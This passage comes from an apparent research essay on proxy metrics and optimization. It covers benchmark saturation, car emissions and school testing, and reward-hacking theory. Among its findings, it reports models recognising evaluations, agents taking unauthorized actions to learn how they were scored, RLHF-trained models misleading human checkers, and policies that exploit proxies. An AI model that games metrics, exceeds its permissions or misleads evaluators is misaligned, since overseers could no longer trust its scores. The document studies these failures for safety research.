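All of these methods depend on a person or model that can recognize the true goal in unfamiliar cases. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory, the designers know which attributes matter most in each new state, and in Shirali and colleagues' theory, the annotators find every error. In the retraining and clinical experiments, a stronger model supplies the judgments. In the trivia experiment and the benchmark simulations, the researchers already had the correct answers.

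Invented vital signs are easy to catch because anyone can compare the note with the transcript. But the physician, like the judge, might miss a subtle misjudgment of a patient's condition. In the example with 100 bad outputs, suppose the experts share the judge's mistake about one of them. The trained model would still produce that output 69% of the time, however many labels the developer bought. Drawing labels from the envelope would show the experts that output but wouldn't help them see what was wrong with it.

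Experts also have to be fast and affordable enough. A physician can check eight notes in an afternoon, but the loop needs new labels whenever optimization produces a new exploit. Some mistakes only become visible later, such as a recommendation system's effect on its community. If that effect takes six months to measure, the system in the first example would have to stay near its starting state until then, which would give up much of the benefit of optimizing it.

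## How long revised metrics last: AI benchmarks, car emissions and school tests

Theory and small experiments can show that a revised test works for a while, but not how long it keeps working in practice. AI benchmarks, car emissions tests and school tests have all gone through replacements, with records good enough to show how many years the new versions worked.

A test can stop being useful because people have mastered what it measures. It then needs a harder replacement, but its old results remain valid. Scores can also rise more than ability does, in which case some of the recorded progress isn't real. Both cases can look the same on a chart of rising scores.

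### A test that models mastered and a test that broke

Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, 22 months later, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The two figures are not quite comparable, because Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, which reports independent tests, gives 55.5% for the earlier Claude Fable 5. The first scores were also low partly because the makers had kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. Still, most of the rise probably reflects real progress. Over the same period, AI models helped to prove mathematical results, including the Riemann hypothesis, that they could not have copied from an answer key.

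The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made the exam, have since refined it into a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted this version in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, leaving 32 points of room for improvement, compared with 92 when the original exam started. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, so most of the remaining room is in knowledge.

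SWE-bench, a coding benchmark released in 2023, takes each problem from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model succeeds if its code change passes tests it can't see. Many of the original problems were unclear or unfairly graded, so on August 13, 2024, OpenAI released a cleaned version of 500 problems, described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

In February 2026, 18 months after the cleaned version was released, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a function name that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for features it didn't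 ask for.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, so the best score was already close to what coding ability alone could achieve. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every frontier model the company tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. Further gains would therefore have depended increasingly on what was in a model's training data.

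OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it has an interest in which tests people use. But Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Saturation across sixty benchmarks

These could be unusual cases. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked at 60 text benchmarks and asked how many could still tell the best models apart. They measured saturation with the index

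exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The index is close to 1 if the top five models are statistically indistinguishable, and close to 0 if they are clearly separated. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). The share was already 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and was 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the difference is not statistically significant.

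The effect of age may be larger than this small difference. The sample includes only benchmarks with reasonably current leaderboards, so it probably misses old ones that researchers abandoned because they were saturated.

The count of 29 also depends on a technical choice. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its number of questions. For example, if a test has 10,000 questions and the top and fifth models score 90% and 88%, its index is 0.82 (high saturation) when it is treated as having 100 questions, but practically zero when all 10,000 are counted. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order hardly changed. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many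 are saturated.

Expert-written benchmarks held up better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Private tests held up no better than public ones, but the sample contained only four private tests.

A benchmark may be saturated because models have mastered it, or because it is too small or too faulty to show the remaining differences between them. The index can't distinguish these cases, and it can be high even when the top models all do equally badly.

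### Asking for consistency

Test makers can sometimes get more use out of easy questions by changing how they score them. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times.

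On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The stricter score for a family is the probability that a model gets all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in total. If a model answers one question correctly c times out of six, the probability that four of those answers, drawn at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c correct answers. The family's score is the product of this probability over its four questions. A single mistake is expensive under this rule. With five correct answers out of six, the probability is 5/15, or one third, so a model that makes one mistake in 24 answers gets 96% for the family on the ordinary measure and 33% on the strict one.

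The top five models averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points when consistency counted. Much of this widening occurs because small error rates add up over 16 answers. The gap still matters to anyone who wants a model to work alone, since a process with many steps can fail at any of them.

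Scores under the strict rule also show that GPT-6.2 Astra mostly failed the same few questions every time. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently over its answers, a single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have given a strict score of about 70%, but it got 92.4%. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, and more reasoning helped much less with these than with mathematics.

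The 86% is the gap to a perfect score, and people might do no better. Human testers got 90.8% of the questions right, on one try each and without tools, but nobody tested them for consistency. The questions also overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong. And the rule has done little to keep the test useful for longer with the best model, which had 7.6 points left to gain on the day the test appeared.

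### An index with changing parts

Many people follow AI progress through a composite score instead of a single benchmark. Artificial Analysis has published one such score, the Intelligence Index, since January 2024, and keeps replacing the tests in it. The version history in its methodology shows how long some tests stayed in the index.

| Test | In the index | Time | Direct replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
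| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | August 2025 – January 2026 | 5 months | none |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (computer tasks) | September 2025 – June 2026 | 9 months | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | June – September 2026 | 3 months | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| 𝜏²-Bench Telecom (customer service) | September 2025 – June 2026 | 9 months | 𝜏³-Banking |
| 𝜏³-Banking | June – September 2026 | 3 months | AutomationBench-AA |

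By November 2026, every test that was in the index in September 2025 had been removed or revised. The company made these changes partly because some tests were saturated and partly because it wanted more realistic and more private tasks. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test, in September 2026 and gave saturation as the reason.

One replacement, the physics test CritPt v2, has 70 research-level questions. At launch, seven frontier models had solved 30 of these in all five attempts, so the index uses only the other 40. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on those 40. If it also solved the 30 easier questions, it would score 84% on the full test. Using only the harder questions means the index can separate the best models for longer, but a reader who compares 72% with a score on the full test will underrate the model.

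### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

European regulators measure a car's carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions by running the car through a fixed sequence of speeds in a laboratory. Until 2017 they used the New European Driving Cycle, a gentle 20-minute sequence from the 1990s. Manufacturers could prepare cars for it in mostly legal ways, such as fitting the most favourable tyres and charging the battery beforehand.

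In *From Laboratory to Road* (2018 update), the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, compared the official figures with fuel records from more than a million cars. In 2001, cars used about 8% more fuel on the road than in the test; in 2017, they used about 39% more. The gap grew faster after 2009, when the European Union adopted binding CO₂ targets with fines.

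Official emissions of the average new car fell by 30%, from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to about 119 in 2017. Adding each year's gap between laboratory and road emissions changes those figures to about 184 and 165 grams, a drop of only 10%. About two thirds of the official improvement therefore appeared only in laboratory tests.

A new test procedure, WLTP, applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. It is longer, runs at higher speeds and gives carmakers less freedom in how they prepare the car. The new test removed most of the gap at once, but the gap began to widen again within a few years. According to an ICCT analysis of German drivers' fuel records published in 2024, the gap for cars with combustion engines was about 8% in 2018 and about 14% in 2022. If it kept growing at that rate, it would return to 39% in the late 2030s.

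Since 2021 new cars in the European Union have also had to record their fuel use. In its first report on these data, published in 2024, the European Commission found that petrol cars registered in 2021 emitted about 24% more CO₂ than their official figures and diesel cars about 18% more. The cars and method differ from the ICCT's, so these figures don't show that the gap grew faster than the ICCT found. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure, mainly because drivers charged them much less often than assumed in the test.

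Diesel cars had a worse problem with nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. In road tests that the ICCT published in 2014, modern diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the European limit. In September 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected the laboratory test and fully switched on the emission controls only then. The company admitted this, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

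The European Union responded by also testing cars on ordinary roads, using portable instruments attached to the car. Software that recognizes the laboratory is of little use there. From 2017, new models could emit at most 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and regulators later tightened this road limit. Roadside measurements have since found much lower emissions from these cars than from earlier diesels. The road test still covers only a certain range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, so a car can pass it and pollute more in other conditions.

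### School tests

The clearest evidence from schools comes from *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues, 1991), a study of one large American district. The district had used the same commercial mathematics test for several years, and its third-graders were doing well on it. When the district switched to a competing test in 1987, the average third-grade score fell by about half a school year. By 1990, the average on the new test had risen to the level previously reached on the old one.

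The recovery after 1987 took only three years and was mostly not a gain in mathematics. When the researchers gave the old test to a sample of pupils in 1990, the pupils scored about half a school year lower than pupils had on the same test in 1986. The old and new tests covered much the same mathematics, but each group did well on the test its teachers had prepared it for and worse on the other.

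Koretz and Sheila Barron found an even faster case in Kentucky, which introduced a new state test in 1992 and rewarded or penalized schools for their results. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), they compared the state's results with a national test that had no consequences for schools. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state test but did not rise at all on the national test. In mathematics, the state gains were about four times as large as the national ones, so some of the improvement was real.

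A single exam can test only a sample of what pupils should learn, and teachers who can predict the sample can concentrate on it. This is an objection to the argument in the blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, by backofmind, that "teaching to the test" ought to be called "not testing the right thing".

### Speed, detection and cost

| | AI benchmarks | Car CO₂ tests | School tests |
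|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of decay | 18 months for SWE-bench Verified | 31 points in 16 years under the old test, 6 points in 4 years under the new one | 2 to 3 years |
| Who detected it | a developer's audit, independent testers | researchers with drivers' fuel records, later meters in cars | researchers with a second test |
| Main cost of a new test | expert time to write and check questions | years of negotiation and new test equipment | new questions, new teaching materials |

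Much of the difference in speed is probably due to how often each group can adapt. An AI developer can test a new version every day, a school gets one set of results a year, and a car maker redesigns a model every few years. Real ability also changes at different speeds. Learning improves slowly in a school system, so a jump of three quarters of a standard deviation in two years is suspicious. For AI models, large jumps are common and often real, so an evaluator can conclude little from a steep rise alone.

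In all three settings, people found the problem by checking something that carried no reward, such as drivers' fuel bills or a test that schools had no reason to prepare for. Similarly, backofmind's post recommends that managers use several overlapping measures, retire and update them regularly, and treat them as a reason to investigate instead of a basis for high-stakes decisions.

Replacing a benchmark requires checking new questions as well as writing them. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, about 5,100 reviews in total. They still missed many faults, and the later audit took at least 800 more reviews. Humanity's First Exam kept 544 of the 1,575 questions that entered its final checks. It dropped more questions for faults such as being unclear or having a wrong answer than for being too difficult.

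Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction*, reviewed how researchers build tests for robots and other AI systems that act in physical or simulated surroundings. They conclude that automation often moves the cost from writing tasks to validating and maintaining them. They compare costs only qualitatively, because most papers don't report budgets in a comparable form.

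### Losing the long view

Changing a test also makes it hard to compare scores from before and after the change. When Artificial Analysis moved from version 4.3 of its index to version 5, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Most of this drop probably came from the change of tests, which gave more weight to areas where open models are weak, rather than from open models suddenly falling behind. The company now publishes a separate Progress Index to track models over time on one scale, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks for the same purpose in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

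Such scales rely on models that have taken more than one test. Suppose model A scores 40% and model B 88% on an old test, while B scores 10% and model C 45% on a harder new one. A simple method is to measure each difference in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. B is 2.4 units ahead of A, and C is 2.0 ahead of B, so C is 4.4 ahead of A, although A and C never took the same test.

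Linking the tests this way assumes that both measure the same ability, and errors carry over from one link to the next. If B had seen some of the old test's answers and would have scored only 80% otherwise, its true lead over A would be 1.8 units, and the chain would overstate the distance from A to every later model by 0.6 units.

Benchmark contamination can distort estimates of the rate of progress even when it has little effect on choosing between models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated how fast the price of AI falls for a given level of quality, measured by benchmark scores. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the order of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two rankings. But it changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6, because the gaps in measured quality between models had changed.

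Europe's switch to a new test gave car makers a chance to inflate the starting level for later CO₂ targets. The law defined those targets as percentage cuts from a level measured with the new test, so a higher starting level would make every later target easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission found that manufacturers were declaring higher values than they had measured, and it changed the rules to use the measured values.

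The usual fix is to run the old and new tests side by side for a while. The American school district hadn't done this when it switched in 1987, so for three years its published scores suggested that mathematics achievement had collapsed and then recovered strongly. Results from the sample of students who took the old test in 1990 showed that neither had happened. Running both tests takes more testing time, and it works best if nobody still has a reason to prepare for the old one.

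## Can better measurement keep up with stronger optimization?

Each remedy for a failing proxy has delayed divergence in some settings and failed in others. Sceptics can turn this mixed record into a general argument:

1. Any set of proxies that people can build shares some error.
2. Stronger search finds that error.
3. A capable optimizer can infer a hidden metric.
4. Revision works only if people notice errors before the errors do lasting harm.

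If so, better measurement delays divergence but does not prevent it. All four premises are open to serious objections.

### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask what would make a proxy completely safe to optimize. They call a proxy unhackable if switching policies can never raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

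In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the robot can raise its score only by cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, and that gains the owner at least as much as a dirty kitchen loses.

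The second proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose the robot can also clean the attic with 50% probability. This averages half a point on the proxy, while cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing, yet the owner would be better off with the clean kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the available policies include every small variation of some policy, an unhackable proxy must rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are when the proxy or the true reward is the same for every policy.

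The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Suppose the true value is x + y and the proxy is x + 0.9y. Raising x by 1 and lowering y by 1.05 raises the proxy by 0.055 but lowers the true value by 0.05. Such a change exists whenever the two sets of weights point in different directions.

The theorem covers most remedies that combine scores. The mean or minimum of several reward models, or a score minus a margin for uncertainty, still gives one number for each action in each state, so the combined proxy is also hackable unless it reproduces the true ranking.

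Restricting the policies rarely helps. In *Defining and characterising reward hacking*, a summary of the paper, Skalse says the theorem still applies to policies close to a given starting policy. Other unhackable proxies exist if the policies are limited to a finite list and differ in enough ways. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this second condition to the original theorem. But such a proxy may be just a slightly altered copy of the true reward, so Skalse doubts that this exception is useful in practice.

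Even a perfect reward is not enough if a developer tests policies in an imperfect simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar theorem for this case, in which some pair of policies ranks in opposite orders in the simulator and in reality. For finite lists of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy do not guarantee a safe simulator. But the paper derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while keeping such reversals small.

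### Asking less of the proxy

A hackable proxy may still be harmless. In the example with x and y, the loss was only 0.05, and an optimizer might never take that step. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", because a proxy counts as hackable if some complicated behaviour has a low proxy score and high true value, even when training is unlikely to find that behaviour. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change.

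A proxy can also rank other policies wrongly and still rank the best policy first. Karwowski and colleagues, who saw the true reward rise and then fall in about a fifth of their experiments, explain this geometrically. In a finite environment, the possible policies form a region with flat sides and a finite number of corners, and some corner always has the highest reward. A slightly wrong proxy is often highest at the same corner as the true reward. When the error passes a threshold, the proxy's optimum moves to a different corner.

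A developer may therefore need to compare only two policies, the starting model and the optimized one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition to such a pair. The proxy then counts as unhackable if the model with the higher proxy score does not have a lower true reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same comparison to define reward hacking. The definition requires only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy produces a policy worse than the base policy.

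This definition leads to a guarantee. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy, then

proxy = r × true reward + √(1 − r²) × error

where the error has a variance of 1 and no correlation with the true reward under the base policy. A new policy can visit situations where the error is large. But its average error can be at most √(C − 1), where C is the coverage coefficient, the measure of how much more common optimization makes some behaviour. (C − 1 is also known as the chi-squared divergence.) Solving for the true reward gives

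true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)(C − 1))] / r

Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1.8. If C = 5, the true gain is at least 0.75. If C = 26, the bound is −1.5, so the new policy could be much worse than the base policy.

This partly answers the first premise, because a proxy with errors can be safe to use even if the developer doesn't know where the errors are. But the guarantee comes from limiting C, and therefore the optimizer. With r fixed at 0.8, a proxy gain must be at least 0.6 × √(C − 1) to guarantee any improvement.

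### How much optimization the data can support

The second premise is that stronger search will find the shared error. Aouad and colleagues studied the related question of how much true reward an optimizer can gain from limited preference data.

In the model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer suitable with probability p. People compare M pairs of answers, which they choose without knowing the rewards or the later prompt. The optimizer then picks a suitable answer with a KL budget of K nats.

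Two limits apply. The first comes from the budget. For normal rewards and any positive t, the average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and choosing the best t gives σ√(2K). The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Nothing distinguishes the remaining answers from average ones, so any gain has to come from those 2pM. The best of that many normal rewards is on average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. Together,

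gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that achieves a fixed fraction of this rate, so the gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

With σ = 1, p = 1% and 10,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 3.3, and a KL budget above 5.3 nats cannot raise that limit. With a million comparisons, the limit is 4.5. Once data are the constraint, doubling the gain takes roughly M⁴ comparisons, because log M must quadruple. A developer with 10,000 comparisons would need about 10¹⁶.

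To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. A curve based on √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, and about 95% to 96% when the labels were noisy. Curves based on M or √M fitted much worse.

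The evidence for the fourth power is weaker than it appears from these figures. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0% against 99.2%), and under that law doubling the gain takes only about M² comparisons. The two curves are hard to tell apart because √log M rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The fitted curves also include a constant, so both rules are approximate. The results, like those of other synthetic experiments, provide no evidence about biases in human labels.

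### When further search does harm

The formula limits how high the true reward can go but does not imply that it falls with further optimization. In Aouad and colleagues' construction, the proxy score of each answer is its expected true reward given all the data. The expected true reward of any choice then equals its expected proxy reward, so extra optimization may be wasted but does no harm on average. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, which requires correct prior beliefs and a correct model of how the labels were produced.

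Search can also be harmless when errors depend on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a proxy equal to the goal plus an error, with both jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Among candidates whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold m, the average goal is close to

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

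If the goal varies more than the error (a > b), then a + c is always positive, so the goal keeps rising with m even if c is negative. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = −0.3, each extra point of proxy score raises the goal by about 0.78 points. But in another of their examples, where the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest when the goal is lowest, strong selection drives the goal to its minimum.

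Whether search eventually does harm therefore depends on the kind of error that remains. The sceptic needs a reason to expect harmful errors, beyond the fact that some error exists.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, offer one. They consider an objective that scores only outcomes and that designers fix before the agent learns about its environment. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold no higher than the value of leaving things as they were. In their model, an objective that keeps a very capable agent above the threshold must contain at least

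D/p bits

of information about what the designers want. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest. D is the KL divergence in bits between a coin that lands heads with probability s, the safety threshold, and one that lands heads with probability q. The value of q is slightly above the average result of optimizing an unrelated goal.

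If s = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p is one in a billion, D is about 2.3, so the objective needs about 2.3 billion bits. One comparison between two outcomes provides at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 2.3 billion of them. But that many bits is only about 290 megabytes, and AI developers train on far more text than that, some of which contains information about human preferences.

Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much larger. They suggest that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that designers might have to describe millions or billions of them because most would prove unattainable. This estimate assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. They relax the assumption by letting an agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but they still treat values in different groups as independent.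 If a few broad principles explain most of what people want, the requirement could be far smaller.

### Inferring a hidden metric

Some evidence supports the third premise. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, although not as well as people could. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that agents in one evaluation had taken unauthorized actions, apparently in large part to learn how it scored them. Still, recognizing a test is different from knowing its scoring rule, and a metric that developers use rarely and never feed back into training gives an optimizer little information. The premise is therefore most convincing for metrics that guide many decisions. But a rarely used metric is still vulnerable, because a model that recognizes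 a test may behave well during it without knowing the scoring rule.

### When retraining is fast enough

The fourth premise matters less if no single mistake is expensive. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training from human feedback, analyses this case in *Low stakes alignment*. Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the total outcome, including its later effects. Let k be the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system to do worse than an aligned model by at most a constant times

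ρk√T

The average loss per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, which shrinks as the system keeps learning. With ρ = 1 and k = 1,000, and ignoring the constant factor, it is 0.1 after 100 million decisions and 0.01 after ten billion. The system still makes mistakes, but developers correct them before they cause much loss.

If one decision can lose a million points, the same formula gives an average loss of up to 10,000 points per decision, even after ten billion decisions. The guarantee is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

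OpenAI's goblin metaphors did little harm, even though the fix came too late for the next model. But if a model made a single decision to delete the only copy of a hospital's records, later training could not bring them back.

Small decisions can also add up if many copies of a model act at once. If 10,000 copies each make 100 decisions an hour and retraining takes a day, k is 24 million. The copies share the same weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes in the same situations.

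Some errors stay hidden for years. A bank's risk model may look accurate until a crisis, when the bank already holds the bad loans. Here k includes all the loans the bank makes in the meantime, so it is very large even if the bank could recalibrate its model in an afternoon.

Retraining can reinforce errors that evaluators miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues asked people with limited time to check a model's answers. After standard training on human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. If developers trained the next round on these people's judgments, they would reward the model for misleading answers.

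Christiano thus accepts the fourth premise and identifies cases where developers can meet its condition. These may include much everyday chatbot use, where people can check an answer and discard it. They are less likely to include systems that control infrastructure or make large financial transactions without review.

### Using AI to improve measurement

The sceptical argument leaves out improvements in measurement. The advances that strengthen the optimizer also produce better judges and cheaper labels. A judge may not even need to be as capable as the model it checks, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one. For example, a simple program can verify a formal proof that it could never have discovered.

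In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, β measures how strongly optimization eventually lowers the true score. Halving β quadruples the KL divergence at which the true score peaks. If better proxies halve β each time developers quadruple the KL divergence, optimization never passes the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β, but no experiment shows whether β can keep falling this fast.

In Aouad and colleagues' model, each extra nat of optimization requires at least 2.7 times as many comparisons. Best-of-n also needs about 2.7 times as many samples per extra nat, so in the best case the number of comparisons has to grow only as fast as the number of samples. In the paper's construction, the number of comparisons has to grow by a factor of 7.4 per nat. Reinforcement learning is harder to keep up with because it reaches large KL divergences without sampling a vast number of answers for each prompt.

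Several experiments support the optimistic view. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained against a stronger rubric verifier, false credit stayed fairly low instead of rising steadily. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model at OpenAI to criticize code. On real errors in code written by language models, reviewers preferred its critiques to human contractors' in 63% of cases. The model also found more bugs than the contractors.

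The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic found about as many real bugs as it did alone, but reported fewer false ones.

However, more capable judges may not be more independent. Hossain and colleagues' frontier judges were much more accurate than the small ones but made more similar errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a better judge can't make up for a faulty rubric. AI-generated labels don't count as additional comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' sense if they all repeat the same bias.

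AI-assisted measurement is most promising where an independent check exists, such as running a program or verifying a proof. Optimization may also improve fastest there, because the same checks supply reliable rewards. To judge a summary, a policy recommendation or a long-term plan, developers may have to rely on models whose data and training are similar to the optimizer's.

### Combining measurement with limits on optimization

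Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the set of possible policies or the optimization itself, unless developers give up optimizing reward functions altogether. Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for objectives that designers fix in advance. They also prove a result that they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent maximizes

λ × average proxy reward − KL

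where KL measures how far it moves from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the goal. (Here a larger λ means stronger optimization.) However few bits the designers can communicate, there is a proxy and a value of λ that do better than those starting policies. The theorem requires that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. It does not tell designers how to find the right λ, and the guaranteed improvement may be tiny.

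Laidlaw and colleagues tested limits on optimization in five environments. In a traffic simulation, a few automated cars helped regulate traffic, with average speed as the proxy for short commutes. When speed alone was optimized, these cars blocked the ramps onto a highway, which kept highway traffic fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. In the other four environments, policies set pandemic restrictions, gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, wrote chatbot answers and watered tomatoes in a grid world.

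The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows. The usual penalty limits changes in the actions a policy takes in each situation. The broader penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence, also limits changes in how often each situation occurs.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Usual KL penalty | Broader penalty | Trained on true reward |
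|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

(For the chatbot, the broader penalty covers only the choice of answer, since each prompt is a separate task.)

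In every environment, optimizing the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, while optimizing it with the broader penalty did better. The "true" reward for the chatbot was a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on it because they had found that enough optimization could hack it too.

The results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best penalty weight for each method by looking at the true reward. Limits can also hold back improvement. In the pandemic simulation, training with the broader penalty achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that training on the true reward did. A developer under competitive pressure might be tempted to loosen such a limit.

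Better measurement can make a looser limit on optimization safe. Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee requires a smaller penalty when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A limit in turn gives developers more time to find errors and update the proxy. Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents could keep learning what people want while they act, by asking about uncertain outcomes or receiving feedback on their behaviour. Their theory leaves open whether such updates can prevent catastrophe.

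A limit requires a measure of how far the optimizer has gone, and that measure can also fail. In the insulin simulation, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy by the usual measure, but over time the small reductions moved the patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range.
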